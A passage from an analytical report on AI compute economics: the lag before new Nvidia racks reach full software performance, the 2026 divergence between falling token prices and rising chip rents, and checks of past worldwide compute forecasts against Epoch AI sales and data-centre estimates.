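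Patel and colleagues recorded some of this progress as it happened. The GB200's maximum output rose by 20% in a little over a month around the start of 2026. The B200's output doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. The H200's output didn't change in one of the tests, because its software was already close to the chip's limit.

The delay can recur with new models and new kinds of work. When Quilici and colleagues tested coding agents on the model MiniMax M3 in August 2026, eight-chip B200 and B300 servers produced more tokens per dollar than the racks. The program that assigns requests to chips could become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the code that spreads this model across a rack.

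In autumn 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* showed the GB200 serving the model Qwen3.5 for $0.069 per million tokens, 81% less than in mid-September. The drop came after the chip had been shipping in volume for about a year and a half. The B200 was still cheaper, at $0.044. SemiAnalysis shows the best setup available at each date, so part of the drop may come from a change of number format or serving software.

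A forecaster comparing two chips therefore has to choose how long after launch to measure each one. Comparing the new Rubin with the GB200 as it performed in 2025 measures both at an early stage, which is sensible for a trend across generations. But someone choosing between the racks in July 2026 could run the GB200 with its improved software, so for them the gain was 1.5 to 3 times, not eight.

### When a new chip becomes better value

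Suppose a new chip costs twice as much per hour as an old one. If poor software limits it to 1.5 times the old chip's output, customers get 25% less output per dollar than they would from the old chip. If better software later raises the same chip to four times the old one's output, and the price hasn't changed, they get twice as much output per dollar as from the old chip.

The GB200 also took time to reach full performance after launch. In October 2025, the B200 still beat it on cost in one FP4 test when each user received more than 90 tokens per second. By December, Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* found that the GB200 cost nearly twice as much per hour as competing systems but as little as one-fifteenth as much per token.

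Poor early results are a good reason not to sign a short rental but a weak reason not to buy, because the lag matters less the longer a customer keeps the chip. If the new chip's output rises steadily from 1.5 to four times the old chip's over one year, its output per dollar matches the old chip's after about two and a half months. A customer who rents it for the first three months gets 9% less work per dollar than from the old chip, while one who owns it for four years gets 84% more. The slow first year reduces the chip's potential output over those four years by only 8%.

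### The effect on total capacity

The lag matters more for the industry as a whole than for one owner, because so much of the industry's capacity is new. If shipments of computing capacity grow 2.5 times a year, then for every 100 units shipped this year, companies shipped 40 last year, 16 the year before, and so on. The total is about 167 units, so 60% of all capacity ever shipped is under a year old. In general:

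Share under a year old = 1 − (1 ÷ yearly growth factor)

If the new 60% runs at 60% of its mature performance and the rest runs at full performance, the whole delivers 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4, or 76% of its mature level. The 60% performance assumption is close to the 63% that the H100 achieved in BF16 training at the end of its first year. It is less certain for serving, because the GB200's 2025 output was about 70% of its July 2026 level at low speeds but less than 40% at 150 tokens per second.

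A constant lag lowers the level of effective capacity but not its growth rate. If mature capacity goes from 100 to 250 to 625 in successive years, effective capacity goes from 76 to 190 to 475, and both grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. A forecast that ignores the lag is too high by the same percentage every year and reaches each level of capacity about three and a half months early.

A lengthening lag does slow growth. If new chips took two years to mature instead of one, 84% of capacity would be immature, and total capacity would deliver 66% of what it would if every chip were mature. If the lag lengthened from one year to two over a two-year period, effective capacity would grow from 76 to 415, or 2.34 times a year, instead of reaching 475. Growth would return to 2.5 times a year once the lag stopped lengthening.

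The average also improves when shipments grow more slowly. If shipments grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, only a third of capacity is under a year old, and total capacity delivers 87% of its mature level. The higher average would partly offset the effect of slower purchases on the amount of work that chips do.

Forecasters can easily count the lag twice, because the utilisation a company measures on its own recent chips already includes the effect of immature software. The 76% factor belongs only in a forecast that assumes mature performance for every chip.

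### Is the lag getting shorter?

Rubin's delay will probably be shorter than the GB200's, mainly because Rubin resembles its predecessor, Blackwell. Much of the work on a new chip goes into kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication. Engineers had to rewrite their optimised Hopper kernels for Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues say Rubin can run Blackwell kernels, although engineers will still have to tune them to reach full speed.

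Public software also arrived earlier for Rubin than for Blackwell. In July 2025, months after volume shipments of the GB200 began, Chen and colleagues found that a standard serving program could stall for 30 minutes on B200 servers because one of its components had no ready-made Blackwell code. Nvidia had released public Rubin software and contributed code to PyTorch and a popular serving program by July 2026, before it reported that Rubin racks were running at customers' sites.

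Nvidia also reused the GB200's circuit board for the GB300, dropping a planned new board because of installation problems, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*.

AI-written kernels could shorten the lag further, but little public evidence separates their effect from that of reused code. Anthropic's move to AMD chips over a weekend, with Claude's help, suggests that AI can rewrite code quickly. Once the software runs, it still needs tuning, and many of the improvements that Quilici and colleagues describe concern how the whole system schedules requests and stores earlier work. One scheduling change raised output by 141%, but it also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A kernel change that gained 2.3% on uniform requests made no clear difference on the varied requests that agents send. AI could help with scheduling too, but code can't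 fix hardware faults such as coolant leaks.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI were among the first to sign up for Blackwell, yet in August 2025 none of them could complete a frontier-scale training run on GB200 racks. When serving models, large laboratories probably get more performance from the racks than published results show. Patel and colleagues reported in February 2026 that top laboratories were already combining FP4 with the methods that spread a model across a rack, and laboratories can also design their models to suit the hardware. Since these companies use much of the newest capacity, forecasts of total compute may overstate the delay if they use a lag measured on public software.

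If the lag fell from a year to six months, and new chips still ran at 60% of their mature performance during it, the industry's capacity would deliver 85% of its mature level instead of 76%, a one-time gain of 12%. Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, will be a better test of AI-written code, because Ibarra and colleagues expect that engineers will have to rewrite many of their kernels again.

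## Falling token prices and rising chip rents in 2026

Better chips and software have made tokens cheaper to produce. In 2026 the price customers paid for tokens also fell, and by late November it was about a third of its May peak. Over the same months, the chips that produce them became much more expensive to rent. Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs exceed what customers pay and that the gap is growing. The two prices alone don't establish this, because it also depends on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour and what rent each seller actually pays.

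### The two series

Phillips (2026) points out in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price covers all activity. The *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* from Silicon Data, which also publishes chip-rental indexes, is the average price of a million tokens, weighted by how much customers use each model. It covers more than 200 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and more than 120 proprietary ones. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, publishes an "effective" price, which is what American businesses actually pay per million tokens. Its token data come from companies slightly more technical than its usual sample, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

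The table sets both token prices beside Ornn's B200 rental index.

| Date | Silicon Data token index ($ per million) | Ramp effective price ($ per million) | B200 rent on Ornn ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 1.00 | – | – |
| March 2026 | – | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| Late April to May | about 2.03 | – | 4.95 |
| August | 1.62 | – | – |
| Early September | – | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Late November to early December | 0.65 | – | 8.92 |

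The token index's late-2025 value of about $1.00 and its peak of about $2.03 are estimates. The first is based on Slok (2026), *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, which reported in June that the index had roughly doubled since late 2025. The second is based on the August value in Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak*. Ramp's prices come from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and the spring rents come from Tunguz.

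The size of the fall in token prices depends heavily on the starting date. By 21 November, Silicon Data's index was 68% below its May peak but only about 35% below its December 2025 level. Token prices and chip rents rose together until May, so on this index they diverged only after that. Ramp's price peaked in March and its April average was $0.72, so either most of the fall from that peak happened within a month or Ramp measured the two figures differently.

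The index measures price, so its doubling meant that customers were paying more per token on average. Slok mistook it for a measure of total spending on language models and saw its rise as proof that cheaper tokens lead companies to spend more.

Rents also rose unevenly. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reports that the H200 fell from $7 to about $4 an hour in three weeks in May. Still, every rental index for the B200 was far higher at the end of the year than in spring, though the indexes differ in level.

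### What a token price is made of

The price of a token depends on the chip's rent, the number of tokens the chip produces and how much of the revenue goes on rent:

Price per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ (millions of tokens sold per chip-hour × rent's share of revenue)

Suppose a chip rents for $4.00 an hour and produces 8 million tokens an hour, which sell for $1.00 per million. Revenue is $8.00 an hour, and rent is half of it. Then the rent rises 57%, to $6.28, and the token price falls 60%, to $0.40. To keep rent at half of revenue, the chip now has to earn $12.56 an hour, which takes 31.4 million tokens, about 3.9 times as many as before. If output only doubles, revenue is $6.40 an hour, and almost all of it pays the rent.

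The actual changes were larger. Between spring and late autumn, Silicon Data's token index fell 68% and the rent for a B200 on Ornn rose 80%, so a seller paying the current rent would have needed 5.6 times the output per chip to keep rent at the same share of revenue. A seller whose contract predates the increase would have needed only 3.1 times. The largest AI companies are mostly in the second group because they rent on long contracts.

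On 21 November, Silicon Data put the rental price of a B200 at $6.94 an hour and the average price of a million tokens at $0.65. At those prices, an operator has to sell about 3,000 tokens per second from each chip to cover its rent. A B200 serving DeepSeek R1 produces well over that at 45 tokens per second per user, but less than half of it at 97. At the average token price, the chip would bring in $12.20 an hour at the slower speed and $3.34 at the faster one. A real seller would charge more for the faster service, and its chips would be idle some of the time, but the example shows that the same rental and token prices can lead to a profit or a loss depending on the speed of the service.

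#### Output per chip and the design of the model

A company can get more tokens from a chip-hour by using newer chips, fewer bits per number or better software. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* reports that Latitude, a games developer, cut its cost per token by 75% by moving from Hopper to Blackwell chips and adopting a 4-bit format. Nvidia's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* reports that another customer improved its cost efficiency by only 25% to 50%. Nvidia chose these cases, so the typical gain is probably nearer the lower end.

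Smaller models also need less computation for each token. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it to imitate a larger one (distillation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce serving compute about tenfold. Some of the fall in token prices may therefore come from developers spending more on training to spend less on serving, which a forecaster who looked only at token prices would miss.

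#### The mix of models

The average price paid per token can fall without any seller changing its prices if buyers shift to cheaper models. In April 2026, businesses on Ramp paid $1.00 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. At those prices, a company that went from splitting its tokens equally between the two to using Haiku for 80% of them would have cut its average price per million tokens from $0.70 to $0.52, or 26%.

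A model can cost less than another without being less capable. The most expensive model in Ramp's April list was GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, at $2.31. The much newer GPT-5.5 cost $1.42.

Average token prices probably fell at first mainly because customers changed which models they used. In June, Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* suggested that customers were shifting to cheaper models. In July, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, still saw no broad price cuts by the big American laboratories, according to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

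By September price cuts mattered more than the shift to cheaper models. Ramp found that the most advanced models' share of tokens had fallen from 53% to 45% since August. This shift would lower the average price by 5% if those models cost twice as much per token as the rest, and by 10% if they cost five times as much. But Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that between 1 August and early September OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to $0.48, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to $0.90. Customers may also have moved between models of the same class, which these shares wouldn't show.

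In its last recorded days, the index fell 18%, from $0.79 on 17 November to $0.65 on 21 November. Production costs can't explain this drop either, because the cost of serving models doesn't fall that much across a whole industry in four days. Either sellers cut prices or customers changed models.

#### Profit margin

OpenAI's summer price cuts can be compared with a stated change in cost, which is rarely possible. Contrary Research's *The Frontier AI Price Wars Continue* reports that, about three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the mid-tier Terra by 20% and of the small Luna by 80%, but left the price of the flagship, Sol, unchanged. OpenAI explained that Sol had rewritten some of its serving code, which cut serving costs by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient.

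A 20% saving could account for all of Terra's price cut, but not Luna's. Even if the two improvements were separate and both applied in full to Luna, its serving cost would have fallen by about 30%, while its price fell by 80%. OpenAI could then cover that cost at the new price only if serving Luna originally cost less than 29% of the original price. So either Luna launched with a gross margin above 70% or OpenAI now sells it at a loss. Both are possible, and OpenAI hasn't published the figure that would show which is true.

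### Prices at a fixed level of ability

Average token prices reflect changes in what customers buy as well as cheaper production. Epoch AI avoided this problem in a 2025 study by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reached a chosen benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarises the result as a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

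Much of this range comes from how hard the chosen score is to reach. The first model to reach a high score tends to be large and expensive, with no competitor, and smaller models then catch up quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Prices fell 31-fold a year in its highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in its lowest. Each trend in Epoch AI's study also rests on few models, so one cheap release can make it very steep.

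Gundlach and colleagues collected old price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it had used to complete a benchmark. Epoch AI had compared prices per token, which flatters models that write long chains of reasoning. If a new model's tokens cost 80% less but it uses four times as many, the work costs only 20% less. The researchers then fitted this relation, in which the score is on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

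log(benchmark cost) = constant + a × score + b × time

The coefficient b gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Across all models, the rate was slightly more than half as large.

To isolate technical progress, they repeated the calculation with open models only. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of serving them. They then divided the remaining decline by Epoch AI's trend for hardware, which left a factor of about three a year. They attribute this to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the figure at 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

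Algorithmic progress of 3.22-fold a year would raise output per chip-hour 1.8-fold in half a year, or 2.6-fold at the top of the interval. Sellers needed a 3.1- to 5.6-fold rise between spring and late autumn, so the rest has to come from newer chips, smaller models doing easier work, or thinner margins.

If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves by Epoch AI's figure of 37% a year, the cost of a fixed level of ability falls about fourfold a year. If the rent for the same chip rises 57% instead, the cost falls only 1.9-fold. A forecast that extended the old hardware trend through 2026 would have included a saving that renters didn't get.

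In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked prices by market tier and found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall 47% and 36% a year. Prices fall much more slowly within a tier than at a fixed score because each tier's models keep getting better. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, however, that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

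### Nvidia's statements of November 2026

On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. According to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive and chief financial officer, told analysts on the earnings call that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. Over the same call, she said customers were renewing long contracts for old Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch.

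Kress's token figure matches Silicon Data's index, which was 61% below its peak that day. Her Hopper figure is qualified by "up to", and a doubled price is unlikely to be typical for H100 renewals. An H100 contract signed at the October 2025 midpoint of $1.70 would renew at $3.40 if the price doubled, which is above Silicon Data's $3.10 for short rentals in November. Some customers may well have paid $3.40, or Kress may have had the scarcer H200 in mind.

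Kress argued that lower prices had increased use so much that demand for chips rose. As evidence she cited OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Its weekly token volume was 35 times what it had been a year earlier and 3.5 times what it had been three months earlier.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, so their growth shouldn't be used to represent the whole market. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* explains that, when several companies host the same model, OpenRouter by default divides requests in proportion to 1 ÷ price². If two hosts charge the same and one halves its price, its share rises from 50% to 80%, even if customers send no extra requests. Galaxy also notes that more than 70% of the tokens come from agents and command-line tools, and argues that such software will respond more to price than people do.

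### More efficient serving, or a price war

On the optimistic account, sellers can charge less because tokens cost less to produce, and customers respond by using far more. This would be an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. On the pessimistic account, OpenAI and Anthropic are cutting prices to win customers from each other, and rising rents will leave them and other sellers with losses.

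The timing and targets of the cuts suggest that competition drove them. In June, Ramp's *The open (AI) price wars* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was considering cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. Both companies cut prices in August. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic could still charge nearly twice as much as OpenAI but that this advantage was shrinking. Open models seem to have taken little business directly, since only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used the platforms that offer them, but the threat of losing customers to open models may still have held prices down.

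EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers used 79% more paid tokens in November than in October at an average price 39% lower, so spending rose only 8%, after rising 40% in October. Among Ramp's customers, AI spending rose just 1.65% in October, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The heaviest spenders, who provide most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, spent 9% more per employee that month after cutting back in August, so it is too early to say that they have reached a limit.

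Chip rents rise when sellers need more chip-hours, so demand should be measured in chip-hours rather than tokens or dollars. If November's average token price fell because each token took 39% less chip time, sellers needed only about 9% more chip-hours. If sellers instead cut prices on the same tokens, produced the same way, they needed 79% more. A price war therefore explains rising rents more easily than efficiency does, because efficiency gains are consistent with rising demand for chips only if use grows faster than output per chip.

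Rents can also rise for reasons unrelated to token sales. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments, which laboratories fund partly with investors' money. A laboratory that raises more money can outbid token sellers for chips regardless of token prices. The divergence is therefore less paradoxical than Phillips suggests.

The sellers' own accounts would be the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. If revenue from serving, minus its computing cost, stayed a constant share of sales while prices fell, efficiency gains offset the price cuts. According to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic's filing shows that price cuts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether the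 remaining sales were profitable.

Prices for hosting one unchanged open model offer a second test. Independent hosts pay market rents and have little room to sell below cost for long. If they stayed in business while cutting prices as rents rose, output per chip must have increased. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices fell much faster than the hosts', the difference would suggest that the two companies' margins had shrunk. Silicon Data publishes separate indexes for open and proprietary models to its customers, but the models in each change, so a researcher would have to follow individual models. Benchmarks that measure the same model on the same chip over time show how output per chip has changed.

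The evidence so far partly supports both accounts. OpenAI cut Terra's price by about as much as its stated saving, and cut Luna's by far more. No one outside the two companies has shown that either loses money on the average token it sells.

Nvidia isn't absorbing the pressure. Its gross margin was about 75%, and the newsletter The Signal cites a report that Nvidia planned to raise system prices by about 17% for the following year. Neoclouds that borrowed to build data centres without a committed customer are more exposed if token revenue falls short. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley thinks up to $300 billion of bonds financing such projects are vulnerable.

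### Which price to use

Token prices suit forecasts of what users will pay. A company planning next year's budget should multiply the prices of the models it expects to run by the tokens each task needs. The price at a fixed level of ability is better for forecasting when AI will become cheap enough for a particular job, but it falls at very different rates for different tasks, so no single rate of decline applies to all of them. Neither kind of price can be used to predict what the best model of 2027 will cost to run.

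Rents are suited to forecasting the cost of compute, including the cost of training. A forecaster who treated a 60% fall in token prices as an equal fall in the price of compute would conclude that a dollar bought 2.5 times as much chip time as before. If rents had risen 57%, a dollar would buy 36% less, so the forecast of chip time per dollar would be 3.9 times too high.

A forecast of a seller's profit needs token prices and chip rents, as well as the number of tokens the seller's chips produce and the rents in its own contracts. Token prices may become harder to observe. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told investors in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. An index of token prices wouldn't cover those sales, though the chips used for the work would still have an hourly rent.

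## Forecasting the world's AI compute from spending and chip prices

A forecast of one company's compute can use the prices in its contracts, but a forecast for the whole world has to apply one assumed price to hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. An error in that price carries through to the total. Two worldwide forecasts, from 2020 and 2025, are now old enough to compare with what happened.

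### Cotra's price of compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on "biological anchors". She used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. To work out when a developer could afford that much, she projected the price of compute, spending on the largest training run and progress in algorithms.

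Cotra started from roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, assuming that training uses about a third of a chip's peak speed. She expected this figure to double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, which would take it to about 4.9 × 10^17 by March 2026. An H100 rented that month for $2.35 an hour and running at a third of its peak speed performed 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

That close match depends on the price chosen. An owner of GB200s gets about 2.6 times as much compute per dollar as Cotra projected for 2026, by Epoch AI's data-centre estimate. Someone renting a B200 for $7.21 an hour in late 2026 gets over a third less than Cotra projected.

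Cotra's projection of spending was further off. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would then double every two years, or grow 41% a year. Epoch AI's study found that the cost of frontier runs grew 140% a year up to 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a review by John Crox, who found from 2020 to 2025 data that she had underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more FLOP.

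Recent models still rely on a single price or a single trend. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware, based on an H100 that costs $40,000 and performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Those inputs give 7.9 × 10^17 before rounding. A price of $25,000 would give 1.26 × 10^18, which is 60% higher. Both results assume that the chip always runs at its peak and that the buyer needs no server or network.

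*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a web tool that turns a path of future spending into a forecast of the length of tasks AI can complete. The tool assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a chip shortage changes the forecast only if the user adjusts the spending path to allow for it.

### Dean's forecast for AI 2027

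*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the compute figures for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean started from how many chips factories could make and used spending mainly to work out what the chips would cost.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
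| New H100-equivalents (millions) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total H100-equivalents (millions) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Ownership cost per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| AI data-centre spending ($ billions) | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| AI data-centre power (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

Dean expected performance per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year and the area produced to grow 1.65-fold, so compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He thought TSMC had plenty of capacity for making processors, and that the limits were HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. He expected output of both to double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

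Dean's total for 2025, equivalent to 18 million H100s, was close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of that year. Data centres take time to install chips, so the equivalent of only 12 to 16 million may have been running.

Dean's growth rate was less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, while it slightly more than doubled in Dean's figures, from a higher starting point. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total sold will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, a third above Dean's 40 million.

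Dean was right about the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and HBM, rather than processor dies, had limited chip output in 2025. His power estimate for 2025 looks low, however. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared the world's AI power capacity to New York State's peak demand of around 30 gigawatts, which is twice his figure.

Dean also expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to reach 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, six times the H100's speed. It reached four times in BF16 and almost nine times in FP8, so his sixfold estimate was too optimistic for BF16 and too pessimistic for FP8.

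To forecast a single laboratory's compute, a forecaster also needs to estimate its share of the world's compute. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, partly because its share would rise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. A laboratory cannot outgrow the industry indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years.

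### How Epoch AI counts chips

Dean's forecast can be checked only against estimates, because chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they have sold. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a calculation that starts from quarterly revenue:

Chips sold = revenue from that chip ÷ average price

Epoch AI converts the result into H100-equivalents by 8-bit peak speed.

Nvidia reports revenue from computing products separately from networking, but it doesn't consistently break down computing revenue by chip. Epoch AI estimates the breakdown from remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, such as a statement that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of one quarter's data-centre computing revenue. It then applies a price range to each chip. For 2025 the ranges are $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200, $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, and about $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. At the GB300 prices,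 $10 billion of revenue could represent 204,000 to 263,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI calculates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell count is about 15% below his. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the high Hopper count partly offsets the low Blackwell count, and the combined total is about 7% low. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or that its Blackwell prices may be slightly high.

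Epoch AI uses different methods for other chips. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's earnings, then divides them by a price built up from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's own disclosure of Trainium2 volumes, and for Huawei, on analysts' estimates.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The data count delivered chips, including those not yet running, and don't subtract retired ones. Epoch AI also says that number format usually makes little difference to the conversion. Rubin is an exception, so as its sales grow, a series measured in 8-bit operations will rise much faster than one measured in BF16.

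### New capacity grows 2.5 times a year

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz used this data to estimate that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023, when the H100 arrived. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) add in *The Epoch Brief* that there is some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

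Epoch AI's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated growth of 3.3 times a year. That figure describes the total of all chips since 2022, including the 2023 surge, while the later one describes new sales since 2024, so the difference between them doesn't mean growth slowed sharply in 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually settle at the same rate.

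One supplier can noticeably affect the quarterly total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from faster chips.

### Forecasts from data-centre construction

Sales data describe the past, so analysts also look to data centers under construction for some evidence about the next year or two. They track these sites through permits, satellite images and leases, and add up their planned power capacity.

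In autumn 2026 SemiAnalysis forecast that the industry would add 43 gigawatts in 2027. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, called this too aggressive on a podcast and said his "hunch" was about 25 gigawatts. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) replied for SemiAnalysis with a picture of 40 campuses due to deliver more than 24 gigawatts in 2027. Most were over half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. They also cited record construction starts by the American hyperscalers and almost $1 trillion of binding leases signed during the year.

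SemiAnalysis has the better evidence. Those 40 campuses alone would add 24 gigawatts, nearly Gerstner's total of 25, and SemiAnalysis counts several hundred sites in advanced construction. Even if a quarter of the 24 gigawatts slipped into 2028, all the other sites would need to add only 7 gigawatts to reach 25. But SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, and its article gives two different totals for 2027, 43 and 50 gigawatts.

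A finished data center adds no compute until it has chips, and SemiAnalysis expects that memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. The industry could therefore complete 43 gigawatts of data centers but have enough chips to fill only 25 gigawatts that year.

Converting gigawatts into compute adds more uncertainty than the dispute over the number of gigawatts. Dean estimated that a Rubin chip would need about 3,300 watts, including its share of the data centre. A gigawatt would then power about 300,000 Rubin chips, equal to 1.2 million H100s in BF16 or 2.7 million in FP8. If every new site used Rubin, Gerstner's 25 gigawatts would power the equivalent of 67 million H100s in FP8, while SemiAnalysis' 43 gigawatts would power the equivalent of only 52 million in BF16.

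Other forecasts expect much slower growth. EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026) reports that the property company JLL expects global data-centre capacity to rise from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030. SemiAnalysis' figure for 2027 alone would be almost half of that increase. JLL and SemiAnalysis probably define capacity differently, since SemiAnalysis puts the total built up to 2024 at only about 50 gigawatts.

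Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the International Energy Agency expects AI data centres' power demand to double by 2030. It lists 93 large sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Compute can grow much faster than power demand because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt.

The computing capacity of the largest data centre is a poor guide to the world total. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than new capacity has grown worldwide. Developers are concentrating more chips in one place, which would raise the record even if the number of chips in the world stayed the same.

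### A check from company budgets

A rougher forecast needs only two numbers. By *Fortune*'s October 2026 count, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That makes up to $740 billion, against about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, or growth of 1.8 times. Multiplied by Epoch AI's price-performance trend, this gives:

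1.8 × 1.37 = about 2.5

At that rate, new capacity doubles about every nine months, as it does in Epoch AI's sales data. If price-performance did not improve, doubling would take about 14 months.

The match is partly luck, because the same method was less accurate for 2025. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% that year, which implies that new compute grew by a factor of 2.3, but Epoch AI estimates 2.7. Epoch AI's version of the check combines 70% growth in spending with chips that become 30% more cost-effective each year, and gives the result only as "something like 2-3×".

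Forecasts can misjudge the share of capital spending that goes on chips, because that spending also covers land, buildings, power equipment and, at Amazon, warehouses. Dean expected total spending by the same four companies to rise by about 42% in 2025 and their spending on AI servers to rise by about 85%, because servers would take a larger share. A forecaster who used the total would have missed about half of the growth in server purchases. The share can also fall, for example in a year when companies pay for buildings that they will fill later.

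Neoclouds, Oracle, SpaceX and Chinese companies also buy chips, and their spending may grow at a different rate than the four companies' spending. Two of the four budgets are upper limits.

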